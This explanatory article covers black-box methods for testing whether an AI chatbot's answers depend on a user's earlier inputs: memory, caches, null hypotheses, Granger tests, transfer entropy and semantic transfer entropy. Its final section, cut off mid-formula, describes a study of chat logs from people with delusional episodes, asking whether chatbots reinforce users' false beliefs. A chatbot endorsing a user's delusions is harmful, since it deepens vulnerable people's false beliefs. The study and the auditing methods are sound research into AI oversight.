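# Black-box tests of how an AI system's outputs depend on its past inputs

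## How past inputs can reach an AI system's present output

Black-box tests of temporal dependence check, from outside an AI system, whether its earlier inputs change its present output. A chatbot may answer a question about dinner differently because of a remark its user made three months earlier. A video site's recommendations depend on what the viewer has watched. People outside the company can't inspect the system for the remark or the viewing history, but they can study records of past exchanges, or send their own inputs and compare the outputs.

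A user might tell a chatbot "I'm vegetarian" in March, then ask for a week of meal-prep suggestions in a new conversation in June and get a plan without meat. The March remark may or may not have influenced the plan. OpenAI checks a similar case when it evaluates ChatGPT. According to *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, its developers can test whether a vegetarian user who asks for meal-prep ideas gets suitable ones. OpenAI can also look inside the system during these tests, while outsiders have to work from inputs and outputs.

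### Logs, queries and the people who need them

Someone with black-box access to a system can send it inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), its code or its internal state. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give ordinary use of ChatGPT as an example, and compare the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car but not inspect its components. They regard this as the minimum access an auditor should have, though how far it suffices is disputed.

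A log audit analyses only recorded inputs and outputs, whereas in a query audit the auditor chooses the inputs. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, makes a similar distinction. As Cen and Alur explain, its rules require auditors to use "historical data" from a tool's real use, and permit "test data", which may be synthetic, only where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. That preference suits a law about what happened to actual applicants, but test data is arguably better for studying dependence on past inputs. People who tell a chatbot they are vegetarian differ from other people in many ways, and a log mixes the effect of the remark with the effects of those differences. An auditor gets a cleaner comparison by sending the remark from one account and withholding it from an otherwise identical one.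 Logs still have a large advantage because they can hold years of real use, more than any auditor could feasibly stage.

Users may have to run such tests to find out whether a deleted remark still has an effect. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the list of sources beneath a personalised answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Regulators need evidence about compliance. Cen and Alur list several laws that require audits, including the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large platforms and search engines must have an independent audit every year. Academic researchers and journalists often work without the company's cooperation, and some use "sock puppets", scripted accounts that impersonate users.

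Developers who build on a supplier's model tend to treat test cases as independent when they estimate how often the model will fail. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 responses that depend on one another can carry substantially less information than 2,000 independent trials. A developer who ignores this dependence will calculate too narrow a margin of error for the failure rate.

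### Notation

Two equations describe the system:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_t, u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(s_t, x_t, y_t)$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the requests in order. In the example, $x_t$ is the June request for meal-prep suggestions and $y_t$ is the plan that comes back. The state $s_t$ is everything the system holds from earlier when the request arrives, perhaps including a stored note that this user is vegetarian. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random, repeating this until the answer is complete, and $u_t$ represents all those random draws. The function $f$ produces the answer from $x_t$, $s_t$ and $u_t$, while $g$ updates the state after each exchange, which is how a remark in March could become a note in June. An outsider sees only the $x$'s and the $y$'s.

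The input history is everything the system received before the output in question, in order, which here is $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t$. It doesn't fully determine the state, because $g$ also takes in earlier outputs, which involved chance. Two accounts that receive the same inputs can therefore end up in different states.

In Cen and Alur's formula, $f$ takes one input and gives a distribution over outputs, with no state $s_t$. They also say that the results of black-box AI audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. This guarantee holds only if the system has no state or the auditor can reproduce the states of real users. An auditor who asks questions from a new account tests $f$ at a nearly empty $s_t$, and so learns what outputs new users get.

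### The routes from past to present

The past can arrive by at least six routes.

- The conversation, resent with every request. Programs that call a model directly usually work this way: Anthropic's interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise has each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" unless the developer supplies the earlier messages.
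- Stored memory. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming condenses many conversations into one memory state.
- An account profile. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor from signals that include the usual hours of activity and usage patterns over time; according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a changed estimate can move an account into the teenage version of the product.
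- A cache, meaning a store of recent work that the service keeps so as not to do it again. In one connection mode OpenAI keeps the latest response in memory so that the next turn starts faster, and Zhao counts caches among the things that separate requests can share.
- Retraining on user data. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has left the relevant setting on, whereas data that developers send through the programming interface require explicit consent.
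- The user, who reads one output and writes the next input in the light of it. Someone who liked a lentil recipe in March may ask for "more like that" in June.

What an auditor can do about each route depends on where it appears in the notation. A resent conversation is part of $x_t$, so the auditor can see and edit it. Anthropic points out that the earlier assistant messages in a request don't have to come from Claude, since the caller can write them. In a query audit, the auditor can therefore keep the final question fixed, change one line of the supposed past, and see whether the answer changes.

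Memory, profile and cache are part of the hidden state $s_t$. A change of settings can move the same conversation between the input and the state. OpenAI offers a conversation object stored on its servers, and Anthropic has a trial feature, message threads, that keeps a conversation on the server until five minutes pass without a request. In both cases, the developer sends only the new message, and the rest of the history comes from the state.

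Retraining changes $f$ itself, but the equations can stay the same if the weights count as part of the state. The state then depends on other people's inputs too, as it does with a shared cache. The user's reactions link $y_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ outside the system's state, because the user chooses the next input after seeing the last output. Past inputs and present outputs can therefore be correlated even in a system that stores nothing.

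Switching memory off does not guarantee an empty $s_t$. OpenAI makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, separately from the personalisation settings. An auditor who uses a memory-off account as the comparison should therefore treat "no memory" as an assumption.

### Prediction, effect and the single case

"Did the March remark matter?" can mean three things, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

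An AI system's output has predictive dependence on a past input if knowing that input improves a forecast of the output beyond what the account's earlier outputs already give. For example, logs of many accounts might show that knowing who wrote "I'm vegetarian" in March improves the forecast of who gets a meatless plan in June. A log audit can establish this dependence, but even a chatbot with no memory can show it, because people who mention vegetarianism in March are more likely to put the word "tofu" in their June request.

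It can be a question about effect: would changing the remark, with everything not affected by it left alone, change the output or its probabilities? This is causal dependence. In symbols the auditor compares

$$P(\text{meatless plan} \mid do(\text{remark})) \quad \text{with} \quad P(\text{meatless plan} \mid do(\text{no remark})),$$

where $do$ marks something that the auditor sets instead of merely observing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first probability is 0.9 and the second 0.3. Then the remark raises the chance of a meatless plan by 60 percentage points.

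The question can also be about a single case, such as whether this user's June plan would have contained meat if the user had not made the remark in March. Knowing the exact probability of a meatless plan with the remark and without it is not enough to answer this. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely random draws, 90 give a meatless plan with the remark and 30 do without it. If all 30 are among the 90, the remark made the difference in 60 draws. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, they share only 20 draws, and the remark made the difference in 70. So for a meatless plan that followed the remark, the probability that it would otherwise have contained meat is between 60/90 and 70/90, or 67% and 78%. Each run shows what a random draw produces either with the remark or without it, so more runs won't narrow that range unless the service lets the caller fix the random draws and repeat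 them.

### The noise baseline

Chance also complicates the question about effect. In the invented example, the system without the remark produces a meatless plan 30% of the time. If an auditor runs it twice on identical histories, the probability that only one of the two plans contains meat is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. A difference between one run with the remark and one run without it therefore doesn't, alone, show that the remark had an effect.

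OpenAI illustrates its memory system with pairs of answers, one with memory and one without. In one pair, a wildlife photographer asks ChatGPT about a trip to Singapore. Both itineraries start around Marina Bay and Gardens by the Bay, but only the one with memory includes the Mandai wildlife parks. Memory may explain the difference, but the parks are well known, and a second run without memory might have included them too. Another pair is much more convincing on its own. The user asks about flash equipment for "my underwater photography setup", and the answer with memory names the exact camera, housing and strobes. The question doesn't contain those details, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have guessed them all by chance.

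Most effects are less conspicuous, and to detect them the auditor first needs a noise baseline, which is how much outputs differ between runs with identical input histories. When answers are classed as meat or no meat, pairs of runs without the remark disagree 42% of the time and pairs with it $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$, an average of 30%. Pairs with one run of each kind disagree with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. The excess over the baseline, 0.36, is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, and would be zero if the remark changed nothing. For whole texts, the auditor makes the same comparison using a measure of distance between answers instead of whether they agree.

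Getting identical histories takes some care. If a tester asks the same question twenty times in one account with memory on, the twentieth run has nineteen earlier ones in its history. Zhao recommends that testers record the order of requests, the boundaries between conversations and what they reset in between. A new model version or filter may also arrive partway through the test, so alternating baseline and altered cases is safer than running all the baseline cases on Monday and all the altered ones on Thursday.

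### Null hypotheses and p-values

Even with a baseline, the auditor has a finite number of runs and must decide whether the excess is more than chance. Testers usually do this with a null hypothesis, a claim they keep unless the data fit it too badly. Here the null hypothesis is that the March remark does not change the chance of a meatless plan.

Suppose the auditor does five independent runs with the remark and five without, and gets meatless plans in all five of the former and one of the latter. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary. There are 252 ways to choose which five runs are labeled "with", and in 6 of them all five of those runs are meatless. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 6/252, or about 0.024. Many fields call a result significant when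 the p-value is below 0.05. With so few runs, one more meatless plan in the group without the remark would have raised it above that threshold, to 21/252, or about 0.083.

A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large. The significance threshold sets how often the tester will accept a false alarm. Someone who tries twenty unrelated remarks that have no effect should still expect about one to come out significant at 0.05. Cen and Alur caution that auditors have this problem when they test many criteria or repeat an audit over time.

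Cen and Alur also compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law presumes that a company complies, the company has an incentive to release as few records as it can, since thin evidence seldom overturns a presumption. A presumption of noncompliance would give it a reason to release more. New York's law asks for a "statistically significant" audit without specifying the null hypothesis, and Cen and Alur object that significance can only count against a null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes the hiring tool is fair, and it is, more data will not produce a significant confirmation.

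A p-value also depends on assumptions that the test does not check. The textbook chapter *Time-dependent Causal Inference* simulates 1,000 days of temperatures and bicycle rentals, then tests whether past temperatures help predict rentals. The p-value is 0.0000 to four decimal places. It is 0.0000 again in a further simulation, where a weather factor affects both temperature and rentals but is left out of the data for the test. Yesterday's temperature does affect today's rentals in both simulations, so neither result is a false positive, but an analyst could not have detected the missing factor from the second set of figures.

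## Testing whether past inputs help predict outputs

For a log audit, the natural null hypothesis is that past inputs don't improve a forecast of the next output. The usual test comes from economics. Granger (1969) proposed it in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* as a way to tell which of two related series was causing the other. The test compares two forecasts of one series, one made with the other series' past and one without it.

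Granger's definition compares two forecasts of the next value of a series. The first is the best possible forecast from all the information in the universe up to the last time step, and the second is the best possible forecast without the past of one other series. If the second forecast has a larger error variance, Granger counts the omitted series as a cause. He conceded that using all the information in the universe was "completely unreal", so he replaced it with a chosen set of series, and he replaced the best possible forecast with the best linear one. Because the set is limited, something outside it may drive both series, and the test can then find what Granger called spurious causality. A positive result therefore supports only a claim of predictive dependence. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, hold that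 only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

When auditing a chatbot for the influence of past inputs, the auditor should give the current prompt to both forecasts. Every answer responds to the prompt just before it, so chatbot logs show what Granger calls "instantaneous causality," in which the present value of one series helps predict the present value of the other. If the current prompt is left out, adding past inputs can improve the forecast even when the chatbot has no memory, as with the vegetarians who mention tofu in June.

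### Turning text into a series

The test works on numbers, so the auditor first has to score the text. The simplest score is a label, such as 1 for a meatless plan and 0 for any other. A sentiment score places each text on a scale from hostile to friendly. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, describe earlier studies that scored people's writing. One followed the topics of Twitter users' posts, and another scored social media posts for toxicity. A third measured how differently broadcast news outlets used the same keywords and found, using a Granger test, that this difference forecast polarisation on social media.

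A score can only reveal dependence in the feature it measures. If a chatbot remembers that a user is vegetarian and drops meat from its recipes without saying so, a sentiment score will probably miss the change. Labels chosen to test for a specific dependence are easier to interpret, but the tester has to suspect that dependence first.

Embeddings are a less selective option. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For outputs that consist of many numbers, a version of the Granger measure replaces the single error variance with the determinant of the forecast errors' covariance matrix, which summarizes how widely the errors scatter together. But if each text becomes 384 numbers, the regression needs 384 × 384 = 147,456 coefficients for each past input, so the auditor will usually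 have to reduce the embedding to a few numbers, for example by measuring how close each answer is to a reference text.

### Stationarity and lags

Granger's definitions assume that a series is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the correlations between values a given number of steps apart stay the same over time. He points out that without this assumption, causality could exist in one period and not in another. He did not pursue that case because it leads away from anything testable.

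AI logs can easily violate the assumption. If a company releases a more talkative model in May and users happen to write longer prompts from then on, the average lengths of prompts and answers both rise, and long prompts seem to predict long answers. Conversations also drift in subject and tone. The auditor can plot the scores, compare the first half of the log with the second, and run a test such as the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is that the series wanders without returning to a fixed level. If the series fails these checks, it may help to analyse each model version separately or to replace each value with its change from the previous one.

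Next comes the number of lags, which is how many past steps go into the forecast. Including too few past outputs is the more dangerous mistake, because past inputs can then get the credit for a pattern that older outputs would have predicted. Too many lags use up data. A common compromise is the Bayesian information criterion: for each candidate number of lags, compute

$$n \ln(\text{RSS}/n) + k \ln n$$

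and take the lowest value, where $n$ is the number of forecasts, RSS is the sum of their squared errors and $k$ is the number of coefficients. The auditor should settle the number of lags before looking at whether the inputs matter.

Such a rule can still miss an effect that takes many turns to appear. Granger defines the causality lag as the shortest delay at which the second series helps predict the first. If a remark affects later answers only after a nightly memory update, that lag could be dozens of turns for a heavy user, and a test with three lags would miss the effect.

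### Two forecasts and an F-test

Take an invented system whose scored outputs follow the equation

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.4\,x_{t-1} + e_t.$$

The inputs $x$ and the random errors $e$ are independent of each other. Both have variance 1 and are white (no value is correlated with an earlier one). We assume the current input $x_t$ has no effect on the output, to keep the arithmetic short.

With the past input, the best forecast of $y_t$ is $0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.4\,x_{t-1}$. Its error is $e_t$, with variance 1. Without the past input, the best forecast is $0.5\,y_{t-1}$, and its error is $0.4\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, with variance $0.4^2 + 1 = 1.16$. The Granger measure is the logarithm of the ratio:

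$$\mathcal{F}_{x \to y} = \ln\frac{1.16}{1} = 0.148.$$

It would be zero if past inputs didn't help. Here they help modestly, reducing the typical size of an error (the square root of the variance) from 1.08 to 1, or about 7%.

An auditor doesn't know the equation and has to estimate both forecasts from the log, and adding any variable to a regression, even a useless one, makes its errors on the same data a little smaller. The F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than that. The auditor fits one regression of $y_t$ on an intercept and $y_{t-1}$, fits another that also includes $x_{t-1}$, and computes

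$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_0 - \text{RSS}_1)/q}{\text{RSS}_1/(n-k)}.$$

Here $\text{RSS}_0$ and $\text{RSS}_1$ are the sums of squared errors without and with the past input, $q = 1$ is the number of coefficients that the shorter regression lacks, and $k = 3$ is the number in the longer one. With $n = 200$ observations and $\text{RSS}_0/\text{RSS}_1 = 1.16$, $F = 0.16 \times 197$, or about 31.5. If the null hypothesis were true, $F$ would exceed 3.89 in only 5% of samples. The p-value for 31.5 is below one in a million. $F$ would vary between real samples, and most samples of 200 from this system would give a value between 13 and 60.

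$F$ depends on the amount of data as well as on the strength of the dependence. With 2,000 observations it would be about 320, while the Granger measure would still be 0.148. With 20 it would be about 2.7, below the 4.45 needed for significance, so an auditor is unlikely to detect even this fairly strong dependence in one ordinary conversation. Pooling many conversations solves this problem, provided that no lag reaches back from one conversation into another and the analysis accounts for the similarity between turns from the same user. Unnecessary lags also lower $F$. With five lags of each series and 200 observations, it drops to about 6, which is still well above the threshold of 2.3 for that test.

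For yes/no outputs, the auditor replaces the regression with a logistic one, which forecasts the probability of a yes:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \alpha + a\,y_{t-1} + b\,x_{t-1} + c\,x_t.$$

The comparison is the same but uses the log-likelihood instead of squared errors. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed outputs. In a large sample, adding one coefficient improves the fit significantly at the 5% level when twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84.

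The size of the Granger measure is a poor guide to how strongly past inputs affect outputs, even where they do. In the invented system, the inputs are uncorrelated over time, but real users tend to stay on a subject, so earlier outputs already carry some information about the last input. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, show how this lowers the measure in linear systems of this kind. In a two-variable system with one lag, the increase in error variance from leaving out the past input is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the last input and the last output. If successive inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest of the system stayed as it was, $\rho^2$ would be about 0.23, and leaving out the past input would raise the error variance by 0.124 instead of 0.16,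 even though the coefficient would still be 0.4. Adding more control variables can only shrink the increase further. In brain scans of ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure fell 39% below their measure of the system's response when they controlled for the receiving region alone, and 73% below it when they controlled for all the other regions too.

In an extreme case, an auditor's scripted account sends the same seven prompts in the same order every week. A forecaster can then work out from earlier outputs which prompt came last, so adding the prompts may not improve the forecast. Granger acknowledged that his definition is not useful for a series that can be predicted exactly from its own past.

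The auditor can also test whether past outputs help predict the next input. Granger calls the relationship feedback when inputs and outputs each help predict the other. Chatbot logs should show feedback, since users react to the answers.

### Turns and clock time

Granger tests normally assume evenly spaced observations, but people write to chatbots at uneven intervals. An auditor can count turns instead of minutes. This works well for a system that receives the whole conversation with every request, because the time between messages doesn't change what the system receives. Counting turns works poorly for a cache, because the server may discard the conversation between messages. If it does so after five minutes without a request, as with the trial feature from Anthropic described earlier, the length of the gap determines whether the past inputs are still available, so it belongs in the regression.

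Missing turns do more damage than one might expect. Suppose the auditor's log of the invented system contains only every second turn. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$y_t = 0.25\,y_{t-2} + 0.2\,x_{t-2} + (0.4\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,e_{t-1} + e_t),$$

where the log doesn't contain anything in the brackets. The error variance is 1.41 with the recorded past input and 1.45 without it, so the Granger measure falls from 0.148 to 0.028. The 200 turns have become 100, $F$ is about 2.8, and the result is no longer significant.

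In *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, Barnett and Seth (2016) study the same problem in brain recordings. In their model, the Granger measure decays exponentially once the interval between samples exceeds the delay between cause and effect. They also find that a real dependence becomes nearly undetectable at some intervals, and that sampling less often sometimes improves detection. An auditor who has to group a log by hour or day would do well to try more than one interval.

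### Many tests from one log

Text can be scored on many features, and each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor scores inputs on five features and outputs on ten, there are 50 pairs to test. Even if no output feature depends on any input feature, 50 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 92% chance of producing at least one significant result.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/50 = 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by 50, and accepts that result and all those before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results at or below 5%. The 50 tests include every one the auditor tried, even those with choices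 of lag and score that the auditor did not report.

Another safeguard is to forecast data that were not used to fit the regressions. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising affects consumption or the reverse, regarded such out-of-sample forecasts as the best evidence available. For a chatbot, the auditor could fit both regressions on data from January to June and compare their errors on July and August. A useless variable that seemed to help by chance in the first six months will tend to make the later forecasts worse.

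### Transfer entropy

The Granger test described so far checks only for linear dependence of the average output on past inputs. Transfer entropy is not limited to linear dependence or to the average. It measures how much past inputs reduce uncertainty about the next output when past outputs are already known.

Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that a log contains one meal plan per account, that half of the accounts had mentioned being vegetarian, and that 90% of those and 30% of the others received a meatless plan. Overall, 60% of the plans are meatless, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropy is 0.47 bits among the accounts that made the remark and 0.88 bits among the others, an average of 0.68. Knowing whether an account made the remark therefore reduces uncertainty about its plan by 0.30 bits on average, a quantity called mutual information.

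With a series of outputs per account, the forecaster knows the earlier outputs too, and the relevant quantity becomes conditional mutual information:

$$T_{x \to y} = I(y_t ; x_{\text{past}} \mid y_{\text{past}}) = H(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}) - H(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}, x_{\text{past}}).$$

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced this measure and named it transfer entropy. He wrote it as the average of a logarithm,

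$$T_{x \to y} = \sum p(y_t, y_{\text{past}}, x_{\text{past}}) \log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}, x_{\text{past}})}{p(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}})},$$

which compares the probability of each output with and without knowledge of the past inputs. It is zero when the two probabilities always agree.

The conditioning on past outputs matters. Schreiber simulated a chain of units in which each unit influences only the next. At one setting, all the units settled into a cycle that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit, because an observer who saw one unit could tell exactly where its neighbour was in the cycle. The transfer entropy was zero, because the neighbour's position could already be worked out from its own past.

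For Gaussian variables, meaning those that jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, transfer entropy adds nothing to the Granger measure. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the invented system is Gaussian, then

$$T_{x \to y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \times 1.16) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \times 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.16 = 0.074 \text{ nats},$$

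exactly half the Granger measure. Barnett and colleagues proved that the factor of two holds in general, for any number of lags and also for outputs that consist of several numbers. Nonlinear versions of the Granger test bring no benefit here either, according to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), because in Gaussian data the two linear regressions already capture the whole difference in entropy.

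Scores assigned to text are rarely Gaussian, so a linear Granger test and transfer entropy can give different results. Suppose a chatbot tends to answer with an exclamation mark after an emotional message, whether angry or delighted. The previous message is scored −1 for angry, 0 for neutral and +1 for delighted, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, independently from turn to turn. The probability of an exclamation mark is 80% after either kind of emotional message and 20% after a neutral one. The correlation between the score and the exclamation mark is zero, so a linear Granger test would miss the dependence, but the transfer entropy is 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. Adding the squared score to the regression would also reveal the pattern, but the auditor would have to think of adding it, which transfer entropy doesn't require.

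Both measures also have local versions, which give a value for each time step. *Local Granger Causality* (2020) shows how to calculate these exactly for Gaussian series, where the ordinary Granger measure is their average. An auditor could use them to find the turns where past inputs helped the forecast most.

### What the estimate costs in data

The regression for the invented system needed three coefficients, but to estimate transfer entropy without assuming a form of dependence, the auditor must estimate whole probability distributions. The most obvious method is to sort the values into bins and count how many fall into each combination of bins. With ten bins per variable, there are 1,000 combinations to fill for the present output, one past output and one past input. Using two past outputs and two past inputs raises the number to 100,000.

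Sparse counts bias the estimate upwards, because it counts chance differences between cells as information. For binned data, a standard approximation for the average bias is $d/2n$ nats, where $d$ is the number of extra free probabilities that the past inputs introduce. With ten bins and one lag, $d = 9 \times 9 \times 10 = 810$. Even if the two series are unrelated, an auditor with 10,000 turns should therefore expect an estimate of about 0.04 nats, more than half the true value in the Gaussian example. With yes/no scores for both inputs and outputs, $d$ is only 2 and the bias nearly disappears, which is a good reason to keep labels coarse.

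Shuffling gives a rough correction. The auditor scrambles the order of the inputs, estimates the transfer entropy again, repeats this many times, and checks whether the original estimate is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. If the inputs are strongly correlated from turn to turn, shuffling them in blocks is better. Cattafesta and colleagues applied a shuffle correction to binned estimates from simulated series of ten million steps. The corrected estimates matched the theory except where the receiving series was very strongly correlated with its own past.

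More refined estimators use each data point's nearest neighbours instead of fixed bins, but they make their own assumptions. Barnett and colleagues warned in 2009 that significance testing for transfer entropy was likely to be hard, whereas the Granger measure has a known distribution in large samples. For most logs, it seems sensible to start with the Granger test and use transfer entropy when there is plenty of data and a specific reason to suspect a nonlinear pattern.

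### Directed information

Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced, is a close relative. It adds up, over a whole exchange of $n$ turns, what the inputs so far reveal about each output:

$$I(x^n \to y^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(x_1, \ldots, x_t ; y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sum over turns gives a total, not a rate. It is about 15 nats for 200 turns of the invented Gaussian system. Each term includes the current input, $x_t$, as well as past inputs. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) treats a language model as a communication channel with feedback and a hidden state, and adopts directed information as the natural measure for it.

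For an audit of memory, the current input is a nuisance. Directed information is positive for any chatbot that responds to its prompts. The chain rule of information splits each term in two:

$$I(x_t ; y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}) + I(x_{\text{past}} ; y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}, x_t).$$

The first part is how much the current prompt helps predict the output. The second, which the auditor wants to measure, is how much past inputs help once the prompt is known.

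### Semantic transfer entropy

All these methods reduce a text to a score before analyzing it. In June 2026 Goodall, Luppi and Mediano proposed a way to skip that step. A language model computes a probability for each next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole message. Goodall and colleagues compute that probability with and without giving the model the other speaker's earlier messages, and call the average gain from including them semantic transfer entropy.

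The model reads the same transcript both times. A language model of this kind processes each token with a mechanism called attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and a table of ones and zeros, the mask, determines which earlier tokens are available to which later ones. In the second pass, Goodall and colleagues set the entries that link the message being scored to the source's recent messages to zero. Every other link stays. The score for a message of $m$ tokens is

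$$\frac{1}{m \ln 2}\left[\ln q(\text{message} \mid \text{source visible}) - \ln q(\text{message} \mid \text{source masked})\right],$$

in bits per token, where $q$ is the model's probability. If a 20-token message has a log-probability of −60 with the source visible and −74 with it masked, the score is about 1 bit per token. On average, seeing the source doubled the probability of each token.

Deleting the source's messages would be simpler than masking them, but it would also change the position of everything that follows and how the model represents the replies in between, so the comparison would pick up those changes too. Masking has a weakness too, because the model processed the target's earlier messages with the source in view, and part of the source's content can still reach the prediction through them. When Goodall and colleagues tried both methods for a different measure, on student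 essays, masking gave information estimates more than 5 bits per token higher than deletion did. They argue that this particular distortion cannot arise in semantic transfer entropy, because both passes use transcripts of identical length.

They tested the method on three sets of conversations, using LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model, as the scorer. The first set was 3,000 synthetic 20-turn dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The prompts described each of the two speakers as cognitively rigid or flexible. Messages from flexible speakers improved the prediction of the other speaker's next message by 0.52 bits per token, compared with 0.46 for rigid speakers. The difference is small but statistically clear. It is harder to interpret, because GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each dialogue in response to one request, so there were no separate speakers to influence each other.

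The second set was 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. For this set, the researchers used the data to choose the number of lags. They tried windows of 1 to 25 turns, subtracted the score of shuffled conversations each time, and settled on 16. The persuader's messages improved the prediction of the other person's messages by 1.70 bits per token, while the improvement in the other direction was only 0.05. The same asymmetry appeared in 98% of the conversations. The score had no detectable relation to whether people donated. Many of the persuadees' messages may simply have been replies that are hard to predict without the question they answered.

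The third set contained 133 counselling sessions, of which expert annotations classed 110 as high quality and 23 as low quality. The therapist's words predicted the client's words better in the low-quality sessions (1.62 bits per token) than in the high-quality ones (0.76). The researchers had expected this, since a good therapist in this tradition follows the client's lead. They repeated the analysis with two other scoring models and report that all the key effects held in direction and significance. This slightly overstates the counselling result, because the p-value for this comparison was 0.055 with one of those models, Phi-3-mini.

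### The scoring model is not the audited system

Goodall and colleagues suggest human–AI interaction as a future application, but they don't audit a chatbot in any of their three tests. In such an audit, the user would be the source and the chatbot the target, and LLaMA would still supply the probabilities. The score would measure how much the user's past messages help LLaMA predict the chatbot's answers, not how much the chatbot used those messages.

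The gap has a formula. Let $T$ be the true transfer entropy, calculated with the best possible predictions from the same information. On average, the score equals

$$T + D_{\text{masked}} - D_{\text{visible}},$$

where each $D$ is the amount by which the scoring model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones in that condition. If the model predicts especially badly with the source masked, the score is too high. That is quite likely to happen, because ordinary training doesn't prepare a language model for transcripts with half the conversation blocked out. If the model fails to see a connection that a better predictor would have used, the score is too low, and can even be negative.

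In the persuasion data, the persuaders' figure was 1.70 bits per token when scored with either LLaMA or Phi-3-mini, but 2.61 when the same conversations were scored with Mistral-7B. Goodall and colleagues therefore advise against comparing absolute values between models and recommend using one scoring model throughout a study. The direction of an effect is more trustworthy than its size, but agreement among three scoring models doesn't rule out a shared error.

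Redden, Wang and Li (2026) make the same distinction in *Causal-INSIGHT*, which uses a related method. They train a model to forecast several series, change one of its inputs and record how its forecasts respond. They say this shows the dependencies that the trained model relies on, which match the causes in the data only under further assumptions, including that there are no hidden common causes.

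An auditor who adapts semantic transfer entropy to a chatbot should also change the mask so that it blocks only the user's earlier messages and leaves the current prompt visible in both passes. If the mask hid the current prompt too, any working chatbot would get a high score. As a control, the auditor can replace the earlier messages with another user's. If those help LLaMA predict the answers almost as well, the gain comes from something general, such as the style of such conversations, and is little evidence that the answers depend on this user's past.

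## What time-series tests have found in logs of AI systems

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tests whether delusional messages from one side of a conversation help predict delusional messages from the other. Nineteen people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots gave the researchers their chat logs. The aim was to compare two accounts of such episodes. In the first, the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. In the second, the chatbot only echoes a delusion that would have developed in much the same way without it.

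The researchers found participants through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and through their own contacts in the media. Ten participants mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and one used GPT-5. The researchers don't know which model the other eight used.

The logs contain 390,447 messages. A language model labelled each one by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes and fiction did not count. The model marked 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages as delusional. These labels are fairly rough. Three human raters agreed with 75% of the delusional labels on chatbot messages and 67% of those on user messages, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

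### An influence that fades with each turn

An ordinary Granger regression gives each lag its own coefficient. Mehta and colleagues instead describe the influence of the whole past with two numbers, a strength $\beta$ and a rate of decay $\lambda$. For the chatbot's influence on the user, they keep a running total:

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}(z_{t-1} + u_t),$$

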